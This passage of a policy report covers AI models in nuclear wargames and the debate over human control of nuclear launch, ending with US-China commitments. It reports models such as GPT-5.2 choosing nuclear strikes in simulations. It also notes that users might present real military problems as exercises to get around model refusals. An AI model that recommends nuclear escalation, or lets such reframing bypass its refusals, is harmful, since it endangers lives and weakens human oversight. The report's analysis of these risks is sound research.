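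Accidents inflate the totals too. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the 21 games included 46 accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. It argues that luck may explain why GPT-5.2 reached all-out war and Claude did not. A rough calculation supports this. Claude reached exactly 850 ten times. If it chose that level each time, and each choice carried a 10% risk of an accident that was equally likely to raise it one, two or three steps, Claude had about a 50% chance of avoiding accidental all-out war.

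The models deliberately chose many nuclear actions, so accidents do not explain the whole pattern. But 21 games are too few to estimate how often rare events happen. Claude's 14 results included no all-out wars, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 19% if the results are independent.

### Newer studies and evidence of restraint

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's game on models released later in 2026. Two studies from August tested some newer models, along with GPT-5.2, in other ways.

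The main evidence of restraint comes from Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the US military. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

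The advice was often inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not be bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

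Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got very different results. Nine models advised a fictional country on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Under the game's rules, a nuclear launch guaranteed victory.

In English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 runs, including the 30 in which its side was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly, but never when it was level or ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in at most a third of runs in any scenario. So not all of the newer models were aggressive, even though the game rewarded aggression.

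Small changes to the prompt greatly changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched when it was ahead. It launched in 40% of runs with the original prompt, 93% when also told to write all its analysis in English, and 37% when told to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may lead the model to think more about their victims, but could not examine the model's training data.

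The same model, GPT-5.2, took part in all three of the 2026 studies.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 results |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 20 turns | Reached that level in 8 of 8 results |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launched in 90 of 90 runs |
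| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

The rows use different units, so they do not give a single rate of nuclear use, but the differences between them are too large to come from the units alone. Whether GPT-5.2 looks restrained or reckless depends mostly on what it is asked to do, so a good result in one test is weak evidence that it would be safe in another.

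### Does the model think it is real?

The countries in Payne's and Touchent's studies were fictional and the situations were plainly games, which gave the models strong evidence that nobody would die. A model might recommend a strike in a game but refuse to recommend one to a real government. Touchent found some evidence for this. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when Touchent described the same decision as a move in an academic game.

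In Rivera and colleagues' study, some models used nuclear weapons even though the prompt said the consequences were real. Those models are old, and they may have treated the scenario as a test anyway. A better experiment would give current models the same crisis twice, once as a game and once as a real request from a government. It would still be hard to tell whether a model treated either version as real.

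Military users might also describe real problems to a model as exercises, perhaps to get around a refusal. The behaviour seen in games would then matter for real decisions.

### The missing human players

None of the three studies from 2026 had people play the same game as the models. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the human record, in which no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But those governments faced real consequences, and people playing for territory on a screen might also use nuclear weapons freely.

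Human wargames offer only a rough comparison. In the experiment on hacking nuclear command, no more than 21% of the teams in any group used nuclear weapons. That is far below the rates in Payne's study, but the human teams made only two sets of decisions, and the rules did not reward them with territory for escalating. A fair test would have human experts play Payne's game with the same briefings, deadlines and accidents.

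*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between models provides evidence about models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such simulations could still be useful for mapping many possible routes to escalation, even though they would not predict which one a crisis would take. Panda and Reddie's objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of human behaviour, but it matters less here because a government needs to understand how models behave before it takes advice from one.

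Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. In public, governments also tend to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing what a model learns from. It also does not explain why models that probably learned from much of the same writing behaved so differently.

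### Advising and deciding

In Payne's game, the models' choices took effect immediately. Payne notes that nobody proposes giving a language model that power over real nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to draft an assessment or suggest options, which people could then reject. Jensen and colleagues' test is closer to this use, though answering a multiple-choice question is still much simpler than the work of a planning staff.

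A human reader would probably notice if a model suddenly recommended starting a nuclear war. A recommendation to threaten one is more worrying because it is more common and sounds more reasonable. If Payne's games are any guide, the opponent might well respond to such a threat by escalating. A tired official who trusts the software too much might accept the recommendation without asking how the opponent would respond.

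Inconsistent advice also lets officials select the answer they want. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers. If the answers are independent, an official who already favours a threat and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The official could then show a superior only that answer, as though the model gave it consistently. Keeping a record of every answer would make this harder.

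## Arguments for and against human control over nuclear use

Almost everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons thinks a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but their reasons differ. Some of the reasons depend on how capable the machines are, while others would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. Human control here means that a nuclear weapon is launched only if a person who knows about the particular situation decides to launch it. A leader who switches on an automatic system and leaves the launch decision to it does not meet this standard.

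### No nuclear wars to learn from

1. People should trust a machine with a decision only after testing it on enough real cases.
2. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, and nobody can stage one as a test.
3. So people should not trust a machine with the decision to launch.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that data from other crises may be a poor substitute, because each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. The Soviet Union had a program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) says that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

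Testing how a machine responds to false alarms would take far more cases than the historical record contains. To be 95% confident that it would launch on fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms, testers would need to see it handle about 3,000 realistic ones without launching.

However, the first premise would also rule out people. No president has faced a real nuclear attack, and Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, note that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. The human record is also short. People avoided a launch in all four of the false alarms described earlier, but four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that anyone who wants to automate the decision has to justify the change, and at present has no good way to do so, but it does not show that people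 are safer than machines.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that a trustworthy system would also have to withstand an enemy feeding it false data. People can be fooled too, but an enemy that stole a copy of the software could privately test millions of false inputs on it, which the enemy could not do with a president.

### Doubting a warning

1. Some false warnings look just like an attack in the sensor data.
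2. Recognising them takes knowledge from outside the sensors, such as whether anyone has a reason to attack.
3. People have this knowledge and machines do not.
4. So a person should judge the warning.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) supports the first two premises with the 1979 alarm, in which a training exercise looked just like an attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov drew on outside knowledge when he doubted that a nuclear war would begin with only five missiles.

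The third premise is the weakest. It was true of the warning software of 1979 and 1983, but a modern language model can read diplomatic reports, and a program could contact the radar sites as the officers did in 1979. Context can also mislead people. In the earlier example, the same alarm meant a 9% chance of attack in calm times and a 91% chance in a crisis. An officer who reasons from the political situation may therefore be most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when believing it is most dangerous.

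Even a well-informed machine might be unable to disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Petrov's decision as an act of disobedience and asks whether military AI could allow anything similar. If there are people at several points in the chain of command, any of them could refuse an order. But a government cannot openly rely on this without weakening its deterrent. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire says Washington is confident its forces would obey a president's launch order.

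### An act nobody can undo

1. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.
2. A state that waits can still retaliate later if enough of its weapons and command system survive.
3. A human decision leaves time for doubt.
4. So a human should decide.

The first two premises lead to a rule for when to launch. Let *P* be the probability that an attack is real, *W* the extra harm from waiting if it is, and *M* the harm from launching if it is not. Launching at once makes sense only if *P* × *W* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *M*, or equivalently, if *P* is greater than *M* ÷ (*M* + *W*). If a mistaken launch would be 20 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, leaders should be more than 95% sure before they launch. If it would be 100 times as bad, they should be more than 99% sure.

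*W* depends largely on a country's forces. A country with missile submarines safely at sea loses much less by waiting than one whose missiles are all in silos. Lin therefore argues that the risks of AI in nuclear command cannot be judged separately from the country's forces. Getting rid of silo-based missiles would make a false alarm less dangerous whatever software the warning system used.

The third premise adds little by itself, because a timer could also delay a launch and a frightened person might decide within seconds. The argument supports human control only if a person would use the time better than a machine would.

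### Someone to answer for it

1. A decision that could kill millions of people should be made by someone who can give reasons for it and take the blame.
2. A machine cannot take the blame.
3. So a person should make the decision.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, see benefits from AI in many nuclear tasks but want "accountable humans" to make the moral judgement about using the weapons. Lin adds that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in such decisions, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official who spoke to ChinaTalk, calls nuclear use an inherently political decision. Software might correctly predict that a strike would destroy its targets, but a president also has to consider whether the enemy's people would keep fighting and what would happen at home.

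One objection to the accountability argument for human control is that after a large nuclear war there might be no court or electorate left to hold anyone to account. Accountability would then have to work in advance, by making leaders feel the weight of the decision. Another objection is that a leader who switches on an automatic system is responsible for the result, much like someone who lays a mine. But that leader has only approved a general policy, and nobody has considered whether to kill these particular people in these circumstances.

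This argument also requires more than a human's formal approval. Lin imagines a fully automated process that begins with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader is a human in the loop, but has no other information on which to base a decision.

How much weight to give accountability is a moral question, so more testing would not settle it. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would accept an automatic system that halved the risk of nuclear war. Others think it would be wrong to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however much it reduced that risk.

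### What the opponent fears

1. An opponent cannot inspect a state's launch software.
2. If the opponent thinks the software might launch by mistake, it has a reason to attack first or to automate its own forces.
3. Both responses make nuclear war more likely.
4. So states should keep humans in control and make this clear to their opponents.

Automatic retaliation gives an opponent little reason to attack first, because the attack would trigger it. Attacking first makes sense only if the opponent thinks a mistaken launch is about to happen anyway, or believes it can disable the system before it retaliates. The risk of such an attack is therefore greater if the system launches on warning than if it waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does.

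Imitation between states is more plausible. SIPRI warns that fear of falling behind could push a state towards more automation or a policy of launch on warning. American proposals for a "dead hand" take their name from the Soviet Perimeter system, though the United States has known about that system for decades without copying it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* concludes that each country may have good reason to insist that its opponents keep humans in control of their forces. The country need not trust those humans, as long as it considers them less dangerous than a fully autonomous system.

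### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automation comes from Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argue that the time between launch and impact is shrinking, and that a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six minutes. If a president cannot respond in time, an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone orders retaliation.

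They considered four options: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on signs of an imminent attack, weapons that would put enemies under the same time pressure, and a command system based on AI. They acknowledged that AI has many failures and that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. They were not mainly concerned with which option the United States chose.

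In the system their 2024 article describes, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers after the election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response closest to those choices. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

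Planning responses in peacetime is a good idea, since a president with advisers and plenty of time should choose better than one with a few minutes. But manual mode also allows this planning. In automatic mode, the system might apply an old choice to a situation nobody had considered, such as a single missile that the enemy launched by accident and was urgently trying to explain.

Requiring the algorithms to agree would prevent some false alarms but also cause the system to miss some real attacks. If three algorithms each recognise 95% of real attacks and their errors are independent, all three will agree in only about 86% of cases. The rest would go to a person, who would have even less time than today. As with sensors, agreement is also weaker evidence if the algorithms share errors.

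The bigger problem is that many of the weapons Lowther and McGiffin list are dangerous because they are hard to detect. Faster software cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. A system could instead wait for explosions before responding, but then it would not need to be fast.

The argument for the proposal is strongest when considering an attack that kills the president and every successor who could give an order, because an enemy that expected no retaliation might be tempted to launch one. But letting lower-level commanders order a nuclear launch also addresses this problem, while leaving the final decision to a person. McGuire thinks the United States has planned extensively for such an attack, and that removing the human would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

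### When the human is the weak point

Another objection is that the arguments for human control compare machines with an ideal leader, whereas real leaders make mistakes, panic and act on impulse. Human control may mean control by one person who is frightened or angry. In the United States, for example, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the order.

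Time pressure makes this worse. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear. American officials proposed some of the most dangerous options of the Cuban missile crisis in its early days, but they had time to reject them. Leaders responding to a missile warning would not have that time.

AI may also come to judge evidence better than people do. The host of ChinaTalk compares AI with self-driving taxis, which he already trusts more than an ordinary driver, and he expects similar progress in intelligence analysis within five or ten years. If he is right, keeping a human in charge could mean that a person overrules a more accurate assessment by AI.

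This is a serious objection to the arguments about testing and context. The comparison with taxis is limited because taxi makers can count crashes over millions of journeys. But it would be unwise to base a permanent rule on the assumption that AI will remain worse than humans at interpreting evidence.

However, judging the evidence is only part of the decision. Suppose software correctly concludes that one nuclear missile will hit a remote air base in 12 minutes. That conclusion doesn't settle whether to retaliate, against whom, or whether to call the enemy's leader first. Such software is more naturally used to give the president better information, as Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. He thinks that the president's options during an attack are limited and hard to adapt within a few minutes, and that well-designed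 AI could estimate the damage and deaths from alternatives, which would allow more moral judgement than the current process does.

Ford also makes one of the stronger arguments for full autonomy. Once an all-out nuclear war has begun, each side may try to destroy as many of the other's remaining weapons as possible before they can be launched. He thinks this is mostly a mechanical problem in which speed matters most, as it does for a ship's gun set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. McGuire similarly expects people to delegate many decisions after the first nuclear use, though not the decision on first use itself.

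This leaves human control over the first use intact, but it is hard to know when an all-out war has begun. After one or two nuclear explosions, leaders might still be able to stop, and a system that started hunting the enemy's missiles would probably end that chance. Deciding whether a war is still limited requires judging what the other side intends, and Ford himself expects machines to handle such questions badly for the foreseeable future.

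### Making a threat believable

Some analysts think the debate is unnecessary because no leader would give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford calls the US–Chinese affirmation of human control "low-hanging fruit", and AI Frontiers argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to defer to a machine. But a leader might give up control to frighten an opponent.

The idea comes from the American strategist Thomas Schelling. Two climbers are tied together on a cliff, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall by accident, and the second may give in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

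A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because the leader making it would probably not want to carry it out. Handing the decision to a machine can make the threat more believable, since the machine would not hesitate unless someone programmed it to, as with the autonomous ships in Horowitz's hypothetical version of the Cuban missile crisis.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear strike would be 50 times as bad for the target as backing down. On a simple calculation, the target should back down if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 2%. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the leader will carry out the threat, it should stand firm. Now suppose the leader announces an automatic system. Even if the target thinks there is only a 10% chance that the system is real and will fire, its estimate of the total chance of a strike rises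 to about 11%, so it should back down.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain, published in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*. The figures here come from their 2025 preprint.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In this first version, he does not explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether they would support Britain defying it.

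They then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the non-automated treatment, humans kept control of the launch. In the automated treatment, AI would launch if Russian warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that the AI system was on.

Members of the public read one of these two treatments, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. In the first experiment, participants also read that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed this wording from the other two experiments to make the test harder.

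Explicit threats had a clear effect with or without automation. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows the effect of automation relative to an explicit threat under human control.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
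|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.6 points higher) |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | No clear difference | About 9 points fewer supported crossing it |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.6 points higher) |

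Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent", which is fair because the MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the automated threat more believable. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought an automatic system would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

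The result for MPs is also fragile. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. It was the only clear effect of automation among the three outcomes measured, and three independent tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result even if automation had no effect.

The scenario also removed the biggest obstacle to such a threat by stating that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that such a system would be extremely hard to verify and that a state would have reason to bluff. They argue that the threat might still work if the target saw a reasonable chance that it was true. The experiment does not show how large that chance would have to be.

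Despite these results, they advise NATO countries not to build automatic launch systems, because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. The threat works by creating a real danger that the state making the threat also faces. If the system had a one in 1,000 chance of launching a nuclear strike by mistake each day, the risk over 30 days would be about 3%. In the Estonia scenario, a NATO aircraft that strayed off course might trigger it. If both sides used such systems, neither could safely count on the other to back down.

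Explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vaguer warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Even so, Schwartz and Horowitz think a state might take the risk if it was losing a conventional war or feared that an attack would kill its leaders. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, a treaty against automatic launch, and wargames to prepare for such threats.

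### Starting a launch and blocking one

Automation that can start a launch, such as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, is very different from automation that can only block one, such as an electronic lock on a warhead. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests adding automated "firebreaks" to command systems to stop AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

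Suppose that a person would wrongly approve a launch in 5% of false alarms and correctly approve one in 90% of real attacks, and that the corresponding rates for software are 1% and 99%. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the errors are independent.

| Who can cause a launch | Launches in a false alarm | Launches in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 5% | 90% |
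| The software alone | 1% | 99% |
| Either one | 6% | 99.9% |
| Only both together | 0.05% | 89% |

The software is better than the person at telling real attacks from false alarms, as critics of human control expect, but giving the person a veto can still be useful. Requiring both to agree makes a mistaken launch 20 times less likely than using the software alone. It also means responding immediately to fewer real attacks, which matters less if the country can still retaliate later.

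The benefit depends on the person thinking independently. If the person always agrees with the software, the chance of a mistaken launch goes back up to 1%. A second program could also act as the veto, but it might share some of the first program's errors.

Blocking can be dangerous too, because an enemy that could trigger the block could disarm the country without firing a shot. In the wargame on hacking nuclear command, some teams that feared something similar gave lower-level commanders authority to launch. A block that the president can override instantly gives little protection against an impulsive president, but if nobody can override it, a machine has a veto over an elected leader.

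Even so, the arguments for human control apply mostly to machines that can start a launch. If a machine can only block launches, an opponent has no reason to fear that it will attack by mistake, and it gives a leader no extra power to threaten anyone. A wrongful block is also easier to correct than a wrongful launch.

According to Lin, AI could also strengthen human control by alerting human reviewers to concerns about people with access to nuclear weapons, and by helping to confirm those people's identity from features such as the way they walk.

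### Would a perfect machine be enough?

If the owners of a software system knew that it never mistook a false alarm for an attack, understood politics better than any officer and could not be hacked, the arguments about testing and context would no longer apply. A launch would still be impossible to undo, but it would never be a response to a false alarm. These three arguments therefore support human control only as long as nobody can demonstrate that software is reliable enough.

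The argument about opponents holds only if the other side can verify that the system is reliable. Even a perfect system could frighten an enemy that had no way to check it. Human control might be more reassuring, but a government would still have to convince its opponent that humans were in control.

Only the accountability argument requires a human in principle. Even if the software gave a correct warning and chose the response a wise president would have, nobody would have taken responsibility for that choice.

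A proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch and require governments to stay below it. Unlike a simple promise to keep a human in the loop, this limit would apply to human errors as well as machine errors. But with so little relevant data, it would be very hard to show that a system met the limit. A deliberate launch by a machine would also fall outside the limit, because it would not count as an accident.

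## The 2024 US-China affirmation and what followed

The joint position of the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons is one sentence long. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, its official summary of the meeting, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

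China's readout contained a matching sentence, which matters because each government writes its own summary and tends to leave out anything it does not want others to quote back at it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He presented it as a foundation for working together to reduce nuclear risks and make AI safer.

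The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, just before a line on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", so AI is clearly the context. Read literally, it also applies to automatic launch systems without AI, such as the fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet planners considered.

### What the sentence covers

The affirmation is a political statement, not a treaty. Nobody signed it, no legislature voted on it, and it includes no inspections or procedure for handling suspected violations. Biden left office about nine weeks after making it, and his successor had no legal duty to keep to it. Xi is still in office, so if China broke the affirmation now, he would be going back on his own statement.

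The United States and China "affirmed the need to maintain" human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a weaker commitment than saying they "will maintain" it. The word "maintain" also implies that humans already control the decision in both countries, so neither had to change anything.

The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could handle the warning, planning and advice, as in the fully automated process that Lin imagines, without breaching it, as long as a human made the final choice. Once the human had decided, a program could also choose how to send the order and reassign missiles to new targets.

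The affirmation does not cover conventional or cyber operations. A state could let an AI agent choose its own route through an opponent's networks, and the agent could disable a satellite that the opponent relies on to detect nuclear missiles. The affirmation would not apply to that attack, although it might apply to the opponent's response.

The two governments also did not define human control. An American officer might take it to mean that a human must approve each launch, while Sun Chenghao's standard for nuclear command would also allow a human on the loop. The governments have not said publicly whether they agree on this, and neither can check what the other does.

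### The road to Lima

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further on their own. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a statement of nuclear policy, contained a similar commitment for the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

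The word "informing" extends the 2022 commitments to parts of NC3 that the Lima sentence does not cover, because warning systems and lists of options both inform a president's decision. The commitments still leave room for argument about which actions are critical.

American officials then tried to get other countries to make the same commitment. In February 2023 the United States included it in a draft declaration on military AI, but the version that dozens of countries began endorsing that November omitted it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a document with similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

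China's wider nuclear policy suggests some reasons for its reluctance. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it wants other nuclear powers to promise the same. Beijing may see a pledge about who decides to use the weapons as a poor substitute for one about when to use them. China has also long resisted American proposals for nuclear arms control. It argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. In July 2024 it suspended official arms-control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. A commitment covering "informing" might also have raised questions about the early-warning system China is building.

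The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had also been running an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. American experts compiled their glossary of terms for this dialogue. Such talks let former officials and academics try out wording without committing their governments. They may have made it easier to agree on the Lima sentence, but there is no good public evidence of how much they contributed.

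Official talks on AI followed in Geneva in May 2024. The two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations that year, and the Lima readout mentions both the talks and the co-sponsorship. In October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security. The accompanying rules barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use.

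The United States therefore had a broader rule of its own about three weeks before Lima. It probably accepted the narrower wording partly to get China to agree. China had declined to endorse the broader version two months earlier, and the text it accepted did not affect its warning systems, planning or no-first-use policy.

### Other nuclear powers and American law

Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. That implies a human decision, but the doctrine does not address AI, and Perimeter shows how much a Russian system might do before and after that decision. India's doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation. Pakistan gives control of its weapons to a national command authority. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to declare who controls them.

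North Korea's position is the most worrying. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers command of its nuclear forces. "Automatically" might mean only that officers would carry out standing orders without waiting for new ones, and no public evidence shows that North Korea has built a machine to launch such a strike. But with this law, North Korea warns its opponents that killing Kim Jong Un might not prevent retaliation. Perimeter was based on much the same threat, and an explicit promise of human control could weaken it.

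The US Congress has been more willing to endorse human control over nuclear use than to ban violations of it. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control.

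The defence act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, took a milder approach. It says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and specifically names the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. This means a person must act for a launch to happen, and failing to stop a machine is not enough. This is clearer than the Lima sentence on whether a human may merely supervise. As a statement of policy, however, it creates no offence and cuts off no funding, and a later Congress could repeal it.

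### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in 2025. On 1 December it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other countries to make similar ones. It also quoted the broader Western commitment of 2022 but attributed it only to France and Britain, although the United States had also made it.

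The resolution goes beyond Lima. The Assembly demands human "control and oversight" of NC3 systems as a whole, while Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and, as far as national security allows, to tell other countries how they are doing so. It lists dangers including shorter response times, distorted information, intrusion and automation bias, most of which remain even when a human makes the final decision.

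General Assembly resolutions like this one are not binding, despite the word "demands". In November the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly later adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. It had little support among the states that mattered most. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), all the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained.

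At the same session, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nuclear resolution got 49 fewer votes in favour and 39 more abstentions. Many governments were evidently willing to discuss military AI in general but unwilling to make demands about nuclear command.

The United States voted against both resolutions. Explaining its vote on the broader one, the American delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. A year earlier, under Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

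The United States could reject a resolution that cites its own affirmation without contradicting itself, because a government can promise that a human will decide on nuclear use and still refuse to let the General Assembly set rules for its warning satellites and communications. But the vote suggests that Washington did not want to turn the affirmation into a wider standard, at least through the UN. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, likewise describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

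Summits outside the UN have not done much better. According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, the organisers of the summit series that met in Seoul postponed the third summit. When it took place in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not. Both governments seem more comfortable discussing the subject with each other than in a large group.

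### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. Xi visited Washington for three days in September. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

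The incident channel and crisis communications are separate measures, and neither is a promise about nuclear weapons. The incident channel would help if, for example, an American AI agent got into a Chinese network without orders and Washington wanted to explain before Beijing concluded that an attack had begun. Crisis communications would matter more if two uncrewed boats had fired at each other. Both depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

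The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It would cover the risks and benefits of AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to machines cleverer than people.

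On the minor matter of the name, the White House described a firmer agreement than Beijing did. It said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry replied only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). The ministry did not say that China had adopted the term, and Chinese accounts of what Xi says have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

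### The Shenzhen understanding

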